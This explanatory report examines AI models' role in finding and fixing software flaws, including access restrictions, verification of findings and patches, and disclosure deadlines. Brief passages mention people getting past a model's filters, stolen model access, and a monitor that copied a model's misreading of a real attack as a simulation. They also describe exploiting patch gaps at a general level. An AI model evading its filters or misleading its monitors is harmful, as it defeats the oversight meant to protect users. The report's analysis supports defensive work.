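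In April, the White House argued in a memo that the abilities of distilled models might not last as companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). K3.1 Pro's results show little sign of such a decline so far.

### About five months

One way to estimate how long restricted access delays attackers is to measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the gap had broadly held. The table gives the comparisons behind these estimates.

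| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Time between them | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Short security tasks |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Short security tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | Attacks on simulated networks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months to release, 5 until the weights were public | Attacks on three newer simulated networks |

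*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reaches a similar figure for GLM-5.3 using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. These are gaps between test scores, and the simulated networks in the July comparison had no active defenders. The same ability also gets cheaper. A full attempt at AISI's older network cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers are increasingly concerned about such cheaper models.

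Open-weight developers would trail the leaders even without restricted access, so restriction doesn't explain the whole gap. It does affect whether attackers can use the leading model in the meantime, and strong filters on a public model have part of the same effect. For example, after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the public had to get past its filters to use abilities like those of Mythos Preview. The delay may be zero for someone who can steal access, as it reportedly was for the Discord group.

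A five-month head start over attackers helps some defenders more than others. Suppose a restricted model finds 100 flaws in a program, the maker fixes 20 a month, and each fix takes a month to reach users. After five months, users are protected against 80 of the flaws. If fixes take three months to reach them, they are protected against only 40. If attackers get the model after one month, no fixes will have reached users in either case. The maker of a similar program who had no access to the model may not even know about the flaws in that program.

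Publishing a fix can also help attackers before it helps users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes. This worked for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Defenders' head start is therefore useful only if software makers also deliver fixes quickly.

### Does the delay help defenders?

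Supporters of a delay say it lets defenders fix flaws before attackers can find them. For example, Mozilla said by late April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. An attacker who gets an equally capable model in September can't use those flaws against anyone who has updated the browser. Restricting access may also make a model harder to copy, since Anthropic reports seeing no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

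Critics reply that the restrictions mostly slow defenders, because attackers can do plenty of damage without the best models. Every cyberattack in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and other familiar weaknesses. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reported in September that there was no sign yet of attackers using more zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), probably because flaws that are years old still work. Filters also led Hugging Face's responders to use GLM-5.2, one of the open-weight models that worry supporters of restriction.

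Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, made a related argument in early October. Lambert thought publishing Mythos's weights in April would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a disaster. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, but more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of change. Then came a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. The wave does little to settle the question, since defenders may have been the first to find a newly disclosed flaw. Even a working exploit like the one for Firefox does nothing until the attacker gets people to visit a malicious website.

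The dispute is hard to settle mainly because both sides can explain why attackers have used so few new flaws. The restrictions may have kept the best models from attackers while software makers fixed the flaws. Or attackers may not have needed new flaws, in which case the restrictions prevented little and defenders lost months of help. The evidence so far slightly favors critics of the restrictions, because old weaknesses keep turning up in real attacks. But most of it predates the public release of K3.1 Pro's weights, and attackers may need time to make use of a new model.

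Researchers could test the supporters' claim by running the open-weight model K3.1 Pro on the April and November versions of many programs, some from makers that had early access to Mythos and some from makers that didn't. If the delay worked, the number of serious flaws K3.1 Pro can find should have fallen much more in programs whose makers had early access. The researchers would have to compare makers of similar size, since Anthropic's partners included some of the best-staffed companies in the world. They would also need to know how many users had installed the November version.

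Attack records from the next few months would also help show whether the delay was useful. If attacks using previously unknown flaws rise now that K3.1 Pro is available, and mostly hit programs whose makers had no early access, supporters of the delay will have a strong case. If such attacks don't rise even against those programs, attackers probably didn't want the flaws that the delay gave defenders time to fix.

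A provider with more qualified applicants than places could measure how much restricting access harms defenders by admitting applicants in random order and comparing how quickly the early and late groups fix serious flaws and contain break-ins. A large difference would mean that waiting does honest defenders serious harm. If there were hardly any difference, the restriction would do them little harm, but early access would also be helping less than its supporters believe.

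## Checking findings and repairs

Early access to a strong model helps defenders only if the model's output is right. A false report can waste hours of a maintainer's time, and a faulty patch can leave a flaw in place while everyone believes it is fixed. Defensive agents produce five main kinds of output, and each can be convincing but wrong.

| Output | What would show that it is right | A plausible wrong answer |
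|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerability | A file that an outsider could send makes the ordinary program misbehave | A crash that happens only when a test program uses the library in a way its manual forbids |
| Severity rating | Someone traces who can reach the faulty code and what they would gain | "Critical" for a flaw in a feature that nobody uses |
| Patch | The exploit and variations on it fail, the program still does its job, and the underlying mistake is gone | A check that blocks one crash file but lets a slightly different one through |
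| Detection rule | It catches replayed attacks and rarely reacts to normal traffic | A rule that looks for the file name in the proof of concept |
| Incident conclusion | It accounts for all the evidence and agrees with records that the intruder couldn't alter | Naming the first infected laptop that anyone noticed as the place where the break-in began |

Claimed flaws and patches are the easiest to check because someone can run the program and see what happens. Severity is harder to check because it depends on how people use the program, and conclusions about an incident are harder to check because nobody can repeat the events.

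### From a crash to a confirmed flaw

If the bank's agent reports the false-size flaw in the image library, the first check is usually to reproduce it. A tester installs the affected version in a sandbox with no network connection, because a proof of concept can do damage, then opens the agent's crash file and watches what happens. Some of these errors cause no visible crash, so the tester also turns on a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program as soon as it writes outside its memory. Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding and fixing flaws, reproduces the flaw automatically and then proposes a patch for a person to review.

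Checking findings by reproducing them misses some real flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines a US government competition in which AI systems looked for planted flaws. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each file once discarded working proofs. Another flaw needed a particular sanitizer, and only one of the seven teams handled it correctly.

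The tester then removes duplicates, because many crash files can trigger the same flaw. Software usually does this by comparing where in the code each crash happened, but it merges different flaws if the comparison is too coarse. The competition included five memory errors in a single function, and several systems failed to tell them apart because they differed only by line number. A more direct method is to fix one flaw and see which other crash files no longer cause a crash. Four teams used a version of this, looking for the smallest set of patches that stopped every known crash.

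Finally, an expert decides whether the crash would be useful to an attacker. If the agent's test program passed the library an argument that the manual forbids, the crash is real but the mistake is in the test program. The expert also checks whether the maintainers have already fixed the flaw.

### What a reproduction test saves

Suppose the agent produces 400 reports, of which 30% are real, and the bank runs a reproduction test that passes 90% of the real reports and 2% of the false ones.

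| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Pass the test | 108 | about 6 | about 114 |
| Fail the test | 12 | about 274 | about 286 |

About 95% of the reports that pass the test describe real flaws. If an expert needs two hours to review each report, the test cuts review time from 800 hours to about 227. But the test also causes the bank to miss 12 real flaws.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, give a formula for what each real finding costs:

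cost per real finding = (cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of reports × share that are real)

If the 400 reports cost $4,000 to generate and the expert costs $100 an hour, each real finding costs $700 without the test. With the test, the bank gets 108 findings at about $247 each, plus the cost of running the test. Without the test, a model that generated reports at half the price would save only about $17 per finding, because nearly all the money goes on checking.

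The test also works less well when real reports are rare. If only 5% of the 400 reports were real, 18 real reports and about eight false ones would pass, so about 30% of the reports reaching the expert would be false.

Reading all 286 rejected reports to recover the 12 lost flaws would take about 573 hours, or 48 hours per flaw. The lost flaws are unlikely to be a random sample, since a flaw that depends on timing or an unusual set-up is more likely to fail the test. Running the rejected files again with more attempts and other sanitizers would take less of the expert's time. The expert could then read only the remaining reports about code that strangers can reach.

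### Curl's experience

Curl's maintainers have struggled with large numbers of both false and accurate vulnerability reports. From 2019 they paid more than $100,000 in rewards for reports of 87 confirmed flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and is still a lead developer, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. Many reporters were submitting flaws that an AI model had made up.

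Curl's maintainers asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting it after only three or four reports. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to submit made-up reports.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April worthless AI reports were no longer a problem and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%. Although that share had tripled since 2025, reports were arriving about twice as fast, so maintainers had many more unconfirmed claims to read. For every 100 reports in 2025, more than 95 were not vulnerabilities. Over the same length of time in spring 2026, maintainers received about 200 reports, of which roughly 170 were not vulnerabilities, though many of these described ordinary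 bugs worth fixing.

In May, curl received its first report from a scan with Claude Mythos Preview, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* that the security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the model was not noticeably better than the AI tools that had already scanned curl, though those tools had left fewer easy flaws to find.

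Anthropic later offered open-source projects a free scanning service, and curl joined. In November the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report described the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the very vulnerability it described. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the share of reports it accepted isn't directly comparable with the shares from earlier years. VulnCheck's count of 19 rejections among 34 reports, mentioned earlier, probably covers part of the same batch at a different stage of assessment.

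Stenberg now says that the false reports are almost gone, and he objects to dismissing the rest as AI "slop" because that would mean ignoring real flaws. In October, curl brought a release forward because one report revealed a fairly significant flaw. The remaining complaints are that AI reports are far too long and that models are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, though Stenberg adds that human reporters are bad at this too.

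A working crash file doesn't show whether a bug is a vulnerability. Anthropic's 45 reports came with files or steps to reproduce the problems, and 41 of them described something wrong with curl. Most of the 36 ordinary bugs would probably have passed a reproduction test. The 2% in the calculation is therefore realistic only if "false" means nothing is wrong. If the bank wants only vulnerabilities, its expert will have many more reports to reject.

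### Who decides that a finding is real

Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are real, but curl accepted only five of 45 reports as vulnerabilities. Different definitions may explain most of this gap. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as a true positive if a security firm confirms that it is real, even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainers won't fix it. Curl's maintainers found a real problem, though usually not a vulnerability, in 91% of the 45 reports, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

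Six outside firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates by 2 November and accepted 6,009, or 94.2%, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic gives priority to findings of high or critical severity, so the same rate may not hold for the 31,590 that no firm has reviewed. It has sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without a firm's review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Anthropic considers the number of patches a slower but more reliable measure of impact than the number of true positives.

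Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck questioned the true positive rate for another reason. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries in Anthropic's public ledger and only 202 fixed ones about five months into Project Glasswing. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear because a withdrawn finding may still be real. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when somebody edits the finding's details and a new entry replaces it.

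The other published figures for 2025 and 2026 also differ in who did the judging:

| Tool | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview on Firefox | 271 bugs, 180 of them rated high severity | Mozilla, which makes Firefox |
| Claude Mythos Preview on Cloudflare's systems | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical | Cloudflare |
| Codex Security on outside projects | 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 30 days | OpenAI |
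| CodeMender on open-source projects | 72 fixes in six months | Google counted them and the projects accepted them |

Pesoli and colleagues give the Firefox figures. Mozilla had to repair each bug itself, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare's team considers its rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. The Hacker News (2026) reported the Codex Security figures in March. They count what the tool identified in 1.2 million code changes, not flaws that maintainers confirmed. The CodeMender total comes from Google DeepMind (2025) and does not show how many fixes the projects rejected.

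OpenAI says that false positives from Codex Security fell by more than half during its trial. That could mean a fall from 60% to 25% or from 4% to 1%. A customer choosing a tool needs to know the remaining rate, preferably measured on the customer's own code.

### Severity ratings

Models overrate severity more consistently than they invent flaws. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be valid but only 1,094 to be high or critical, so nearly a third of the valid findings were overrated. Maintainers are even stricter than reviewers. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

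A plausible reason is that a model can read the faulty code but has no information about how people use it. Stenberg describes reports that depend on combinations of curl options nobody is likely to try. Garrity suspects that the model judged severity generically, without detailed instructions from someone who knows how to rate it. Better tools may help, and OpenAI says it has cut the rate of overrated findings in Codex Security by more than 90%.

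Maintainers' ratings may not be right for every customer. Suppose the image library's volunteers rate the false-size flaw as medium because most programs open only their owners' pictures. The flaw is serious for the bank because it opens files from strangers on a server that can reach client records. The bank should start with the maintainers' rating, then check who can reach the code and what else runs on that machine.

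### A patch that passes its tests

A correct patch has to stop the exploit, fix the underlying flaw and keep the program's existing functions working. If it only stops the exploit, an attacker can change the exploit slightly and try again. If it breaks something people rely on, they may go back to the old, vulnerable version.

Suppose the crash file for the image library is a colour picture that claims to be 100 by 100 pixels but contains data for 500 by 500. The library sets aside memory for 10,000 pixels and then writes 250,000. Each of these patches blocks the crash file and passes the library's own tests:

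| Patch | What happens in use |
|---|---|
| Refuse any picture with more than 200,000 pixels | A file that claims 10,000 pixels and contains 40,000 still overflows the memory, and ordinary photographs no longer open |
| Check the amount of data, but only for colour pictures | A greyscale file causes the same overflow |
| Check the amount of data everywhere, but forget to release the memory after refusing a file | The bank's server runs out of memory after enough bad files |
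| Check the amount of data everywhere and release the memory | The library refuses false sizes and opens honest pictures |

The volunteers wrote the tests for other purposes, so the tests don't distinguish between these patches. The sample pictures are small and mostly in colour, and none has a false size. Passing the tests shows only that a patch didn't break anything the volunteers thought to test.

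### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best evidence on patching comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that Zhang and colleagues studied. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it for two years with a health research agency. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist's system ran for about 143 hours without human help, with $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in AI model credits.

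The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs. They wrote most of them specially, so that the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. A system could submit a file that triggered a flaw, a patch, or a verdict on whether a warning from another tool was correct. It could also link results about the same flaw. A patch earned up to six points and a triggering file up to two. Systems lost points for wrong links because these would waste a developer's time.

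According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. That is 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Some early reports give lower percentages because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams found 83 more vulnerabilities in real software during a follow-up that ended in March 2026.

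DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a triggering file or a correct verdict on a warning, so $152 is not the average cost of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That overestimates the cost of using one well-run system, because seven teams were duplicating each other's work. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems or having people check the patches.

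The scores are a poor guide to how well each system could judge code. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running. One of the programs needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two rival systems. Many of the flaws were also fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 using ordinary fuzzing with no AI.

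### How often patches were wrong

The organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the final and found wrong ones that had passed the automatic tests. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches were wrong, as were about 21% of those from Trail of Bits, which came second. Two other teams did much worse, with 68% and 77% of their patches wrong, mainly because they submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two programs. Shellphish got every patch right but submitted few.

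Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler patching agents on the same flaws, giving them the crash files so that they only had to write repairs. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but experts rejected the patches for 20 of these. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and experts rejected those for 26. Both agents used a Claude model from early 2025, so current models probably do better.

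Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, an agent would limit the number of iterations without fixing the mistake that caused the loop. Other patches repaired only the place where the crash appeared. In a real image library, one patch stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges, because the repaired code had to take neighbouring pixels into account. Another patch removed a line that released memory, causing a memory leak.

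The more accurate systems tested each patch against several crash files, fuzzed the patched program again, or had a model reconsider the repair. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. A developer can also run the old and new versions on thousands of ordinary files and check every difference in their output, which would have revealed the wrong colours.

Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* describes how Google now checks AI-written patches for Chrome. One agent writes several candidate patches, another picks the best, and a third writes tests to verify the fix on every type of device Chrome supports. A person then reviews the result. The count of 1,072 fixed bugs doesn't show how many fixes were incomplete, which may become clear only when someone finds a way around one.

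Having people review patches costs far more than having AI write them. AI use by the second agent in the study cost about $222, and experts then spent a working week checking its output. Many comparisons of patching agents therefore begin with automatic checks. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), a patch had to apply cleanly, compile, pass the program's tests and stop the original crash. The rejected patches had passed much the same checks, so a pass rate based on these checks alone overstates how many patches are correct.

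### Detection rules and incident conclusions

While the bank waits for a patch, its agent writes a rule to detect files that exploit the false-size flaw. If the rule looks for pictures with a stated size of exactly 100 by 100 pixels, it catches the crash file but misses an attacker's file with a stated width of 101. If it flags every picture with more data than it should have, it may also catch harmless files from cameras that store extra information at the end. With 200,000 uploads a day, a rule that wrongly flags 0.1% of them produces 200 false alerts a day.

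The bank can test the rule on a month of stored uploads and on many variations of the attack. Someone other than the rule's author should write the variations. An agent that misunderstood the flaw would write attacks based on the same misunderstanding, and the rule would catch them all.

Conclusions about incidents are harder to test. Suppose the agent concludes that an intruder came in through the supplier that services the cash machines, because it found a login from the supplier's address. If that is right, the firewall's records should show the supplier's connection before anything strange happened inside the bank. An earlier suspicious login somewhere else would mean the conclusion is wrong or incomplete. The engineer should look for such evidence before acting, since a wrong conclusion could lead the bank to cut off the supplier and leave open the route the intruder actually used.

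Most alerts never get this much attention. In the study of alert-handling agents described earlier, the researchers could count missed attacks because they knew which alerts in their scenario came from an attack. The bank doesn't know which of its own alerts came from attacks, so an engineer has to reread a random sample of those the agent closed.

If the bank rereads 100 of 1,000 closed alerts and finds no real attacks, it could still have missed as many as 30. Even if 3% of the closed alerts were real attacks, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in 20. The bank can test the agent more directly by staging a few attacks and seeing whether the agent reports them, but this only covers the kinds of attack that the bank thinks to stage.

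### When one model checks another

A second model is a cheap reviewer, and it helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one model checks 100 faulty patches and wrongly accepts 20. A second model with the same error rate and independent mistakes would accept only about four of those 20. If the two models shared most of their weaknesses, the second might accept 15.

The competition data suggest that failures overlap. Of the 63 planted flaws, Claude Code failed to patch 30 correctly and the other agent failed on 32. Both failed on 27, compared with about 15 if their failures had been independent. Some flaws are harder for any system, and both agents ran on the same Claude model, which could help explain the overlap. These were failures to write patches, so they are only indirect evidence about models that judge other models' work.

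More direct evidence comes from 13 warnings that the organisers sent the systems to judge, eight of which were correct. Two teams relied mainly on a model's opinion. One got ten verdicts right and the other nine, while accepting every warning would have got eight right. Two teams that first looked for a matching crash made no mistakes, but one judged only seven warnings and the other only one. Team Atlanta also looked for matching crashes and wrongly accepted two of the false warnings. Thirteen warnings are too few to rank the methods, but the results give little reason to trust a model's opinion on its own.

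A checker can also copy a mistake from the material it reads, as Anthropic's monitor did when it treated a real attack as a simulation because Mythos 5 had done so. The bank should therefore give a second model the code and the crash file without the first model's explanation. Using a model from another company may help, but models trained on similar material can still make the same mistakes.

Running the program is a better second check because the result doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the code. Google combines the two approaches by giving CodeMender flaws that OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service, has already reproduced. Google says OSS-Fuzz produces almost no false positives, while tools that rely only on agents often produce many.

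The bank can measure how much a second model adds by mixing patches it knows are faulty into the ones the models check. If the first model accepts 20 of the faulty patches and the second rejects only two of those, the bank should spend its money on more tests or an expert's time instead.

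## Storing, disclosing and fixing the flaws found

When an expert confirms the false-size flaw, the bank has a report and a crash file that could help someone attack any user of the image library who hasn't installed a fix. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024 and up to $3 million for Chrome exploits. A crash file is worth far less than these finished attacks, but a thief who stole hundreds of confirmed flaws could skip the search for flaws and start turning the most promising ones into attacks.

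### How unfixed flaws accumulate

AI adds to this store whenever it finds flaws faster than people repair them. The rates in this table are made up:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws confirmed each month | 100 | 200 |
| Flaws fixed each month | 60 | 90 |
| Unfixed after 12 months | 480 | 1,320 |
| Time to clear the backlog if discovery then stopped | 8 months | Nearly 15 months |

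With the newer model, maintainers work 50% faster but still end the year with almost three times as many unfixed flaws. Discovery may eventually slow because a program has a limited number of flaws, but developers keep writing new code, and better models find flaws that earlier ones missed.

Outsiders can also find the stored flaws. If they have a 5% chance each month of finding any particular flaw, they will find about 24 of the 480 in the next month. A flaw that stays secret for 90 days has a 14% chance of rediscovery, compared with 5% over 30 days. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the 90-day chance rises to 49%.

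Separate teams do sometimes find the same flaw. In October, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described how the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Another firm, Wiz, found it independently.

A publication deadline shrinks the backlog only if it makes maintainers fix flaws faster. If the finder publishes every flaw after 30 days and maintainers still fix only 60 of every 100, at least 40 of every 100 become public without a fix.

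### Keeping a flaw secret and proving it exists

The bank can make theft harder by limiting copies. Only the people working on the repair need the crash file, so the bank can encrypt it, keep it out of the ordinary bug tracker and record who opens it. The bank can't control copies held by others, because the AI provider may have the agent's answer in its logs for 30 days, and any outside expert who checked the flaw may have kept the file.

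Companies publish little about how they store details of the flaws they find. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) restricts access to the mailing list used for its reports. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers reporting and publication but not storage, even though six outside firms handle details of the flaws they check for Anthropic.

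A finder may want to prove that it knew about a flaw without revealing it. Anthropic does this with a public ledger of fingerprints, made with the kind of hash function described earlier. It publishes a finding's fingerprint first and the details later, so anyone can check that the two match. An entry starts with only a fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings after telling the maintainers, and names the project when the disclosure period ends. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

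A matching fingerprint proves that Anthropic had written the text, but a false report would also have a valid fingerprint. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the fingerprint, so an outsider who wants proof of timing needs a saved copy of the ledger. Someone could also guess a short, predictable description and check the guess against the fingerprint. Adding a long random string to the text before calculating the fingerprint prevents this.

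Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reveals more. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team names the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed several flaws in Apple software in early November, days after Apple received the reports. Customers learn that a fix should be coming. Attackers also learn where to look, which helps them more now that a model can search the named product with little effort.

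### Deadlines and human checks

Coordinated disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing it later, normally after a fix or a deadline. In the bank's case, someone writes to the volunteers' private security address with the crash file and a suggested patch. The volunteers check the report, prepare a new version and agree on a release date. On that date they publish an advisory that lists affected versions and tells users how to protect themselves. The deadline gives a slow maker a reason to act, and if no fix arrives, publication at least lets users block suspicious files or stop using the library.

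The three companies' policies differ most in how long they wait:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days for reports sent in 2026; from January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others | None | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Flaws that attackers already use | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without the maker's consent | 7 days |
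| Check before reporting | A human researcher, with exceptions | A security engineer | Reports only flaws with demonstrated security impact |
| Full details after a fix | Usually 30 days later, under the 2027 rules | Usually with the maker's consent | On the original deadline |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives rediscovery as the reason for the change. Anthropic can give a maker 14 more days if the maker is making progress, and longer for critical infrastructure or flaws in a shared technical standard. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It hasn't always kept to its deadlines. In November, it still hadn't published some serious flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

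Project Zero used to give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over whether each one is fixed. Since 13 November it has published on the deadline whether or not a fix exists, with rare exceptions. Software makers warned that shortening deadlines suddenly would expose users, or lead some makers to stop trying to meet them, so Google is shortening them in stages.

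Under the 60-day rule, a maker that releases a fix on day 59 leaves users one day to install it before the details appear. Silvanovich argues that waiting longer gives users a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately. Lee's Firefox exploits support this. But a published explanation helps attackers who lack the money or skill to work out the flaw themselves. Anthropic's 30-day wait therefore still seems useful for software that people update slowly, and less useful for a browser that updates itself.

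The companies also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are as likely to find a mild flaw as a serious one. Even if so, the serious flaw does more harm, and a maker with limited staff should fix it first. Makers told Google that a strict deadline could push them to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before worse ones reported by others. Anthropic sets deadlines by severity and generally accepts the maintainer's rating. Since maintainers give lower ratings than Claude does, many flaws that Claude rates as serious will probably get 45 days.

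OpenAI's policy puts the least pressure on small projects, but it sets no deadline that outsiders could use to judge whether OpenAI has waited too long. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software, which is sensible but gives it a head start over other users.

Anthropic's human review is less complete than its general rule suggests. Of the findings it had reported by early November, it sent about 63% without an outside firm's check. Its new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, so maintainers don't have to disprove a model's mistake before a deadline.

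### How many flaws get fixed

By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and, as far as Anthropic knew, fixed 629, or about one in eight of those reported. That share should rise, because fixes take time, but it will never reach 100%, since some reports are wrong or describe problems that maintainers don't think are worth fixing. The count doesn't show how many users have installed the fixes.

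Only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that the outside firms had confirmed had gone to the maintainers of the projects concerned. Someone else had already reported some of the other 4,147. Anthropic knows about the rest, but the people who could fix them may not. Anthropic blames a lack of capacity to review and report them.

Another 31,590 candidates were waiting for review. Even if the firms had done all 6,376 of their reviews in the seven months from April, they would need almost three more years to finish at that pace, assuming no new candidates arrived. When the list stood at 23,019 candidates, VulnCheck warned that attackers might find and use some of the flaws before Anthropic got to them.

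Some software makers can handle large numbers of flaws. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026. Mozilla has paid staff and had built a system that tests findings, removes duplicates and checks patches.

The image library has two volunteers. If each has five hours a week and each flaw takes eight hours, from reading the report to releasing the fix, they can fix about five a month. A batch of 45 reports, like the one curl received in November, would take them more than eight months. If every report had a 30-day disclosure deadline, about 40 of the flaws would become public before they were fixed.

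Anthropic therefore tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports, and includes a suggested patch where it can. Eligible maintainers can also get six months of free access to Claude. These measures save some work, but somebody still has to check that each patch is right. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on open-source software to pay for more of this work. The bank might do more good by lending the volunteers an engineer for a month than by running another scan.

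### HAWK

A flaw in cryptography can be harder to repair because, if it lies in the mathematics, everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. HAWK is a method of making digital signatures, which show who issued a message or program and that nobody has changed it. Its designers had proposed it as a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

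In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Halving a strength of 128 bits to 64 cuts the number of steps an attacker needs from about 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁶⁴, which is roughly 18 billion billion times fewer.

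Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack put no users at risk and kept a weak design from becoming a standard. Other cryptographers could check the attack against the public design. According to PostQuantum.com, the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The withdrawal is good evidence that the attack works, since the designers had the most reason to look for a mistake in it. Outsiders have a harder time checking how much of the work was done by the model rather than the researcher.

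### The weaknesses announced in December

Five months later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

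The public can check very little of this. The companies say there is no immediate threat, but that could mean that the attack needs an enormous computer or only that few people know how to do it. The exact dates of discovery are secret, so outsiders can't tell how long the government knew before other users did. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but this is evidence only to people who trust the agency.

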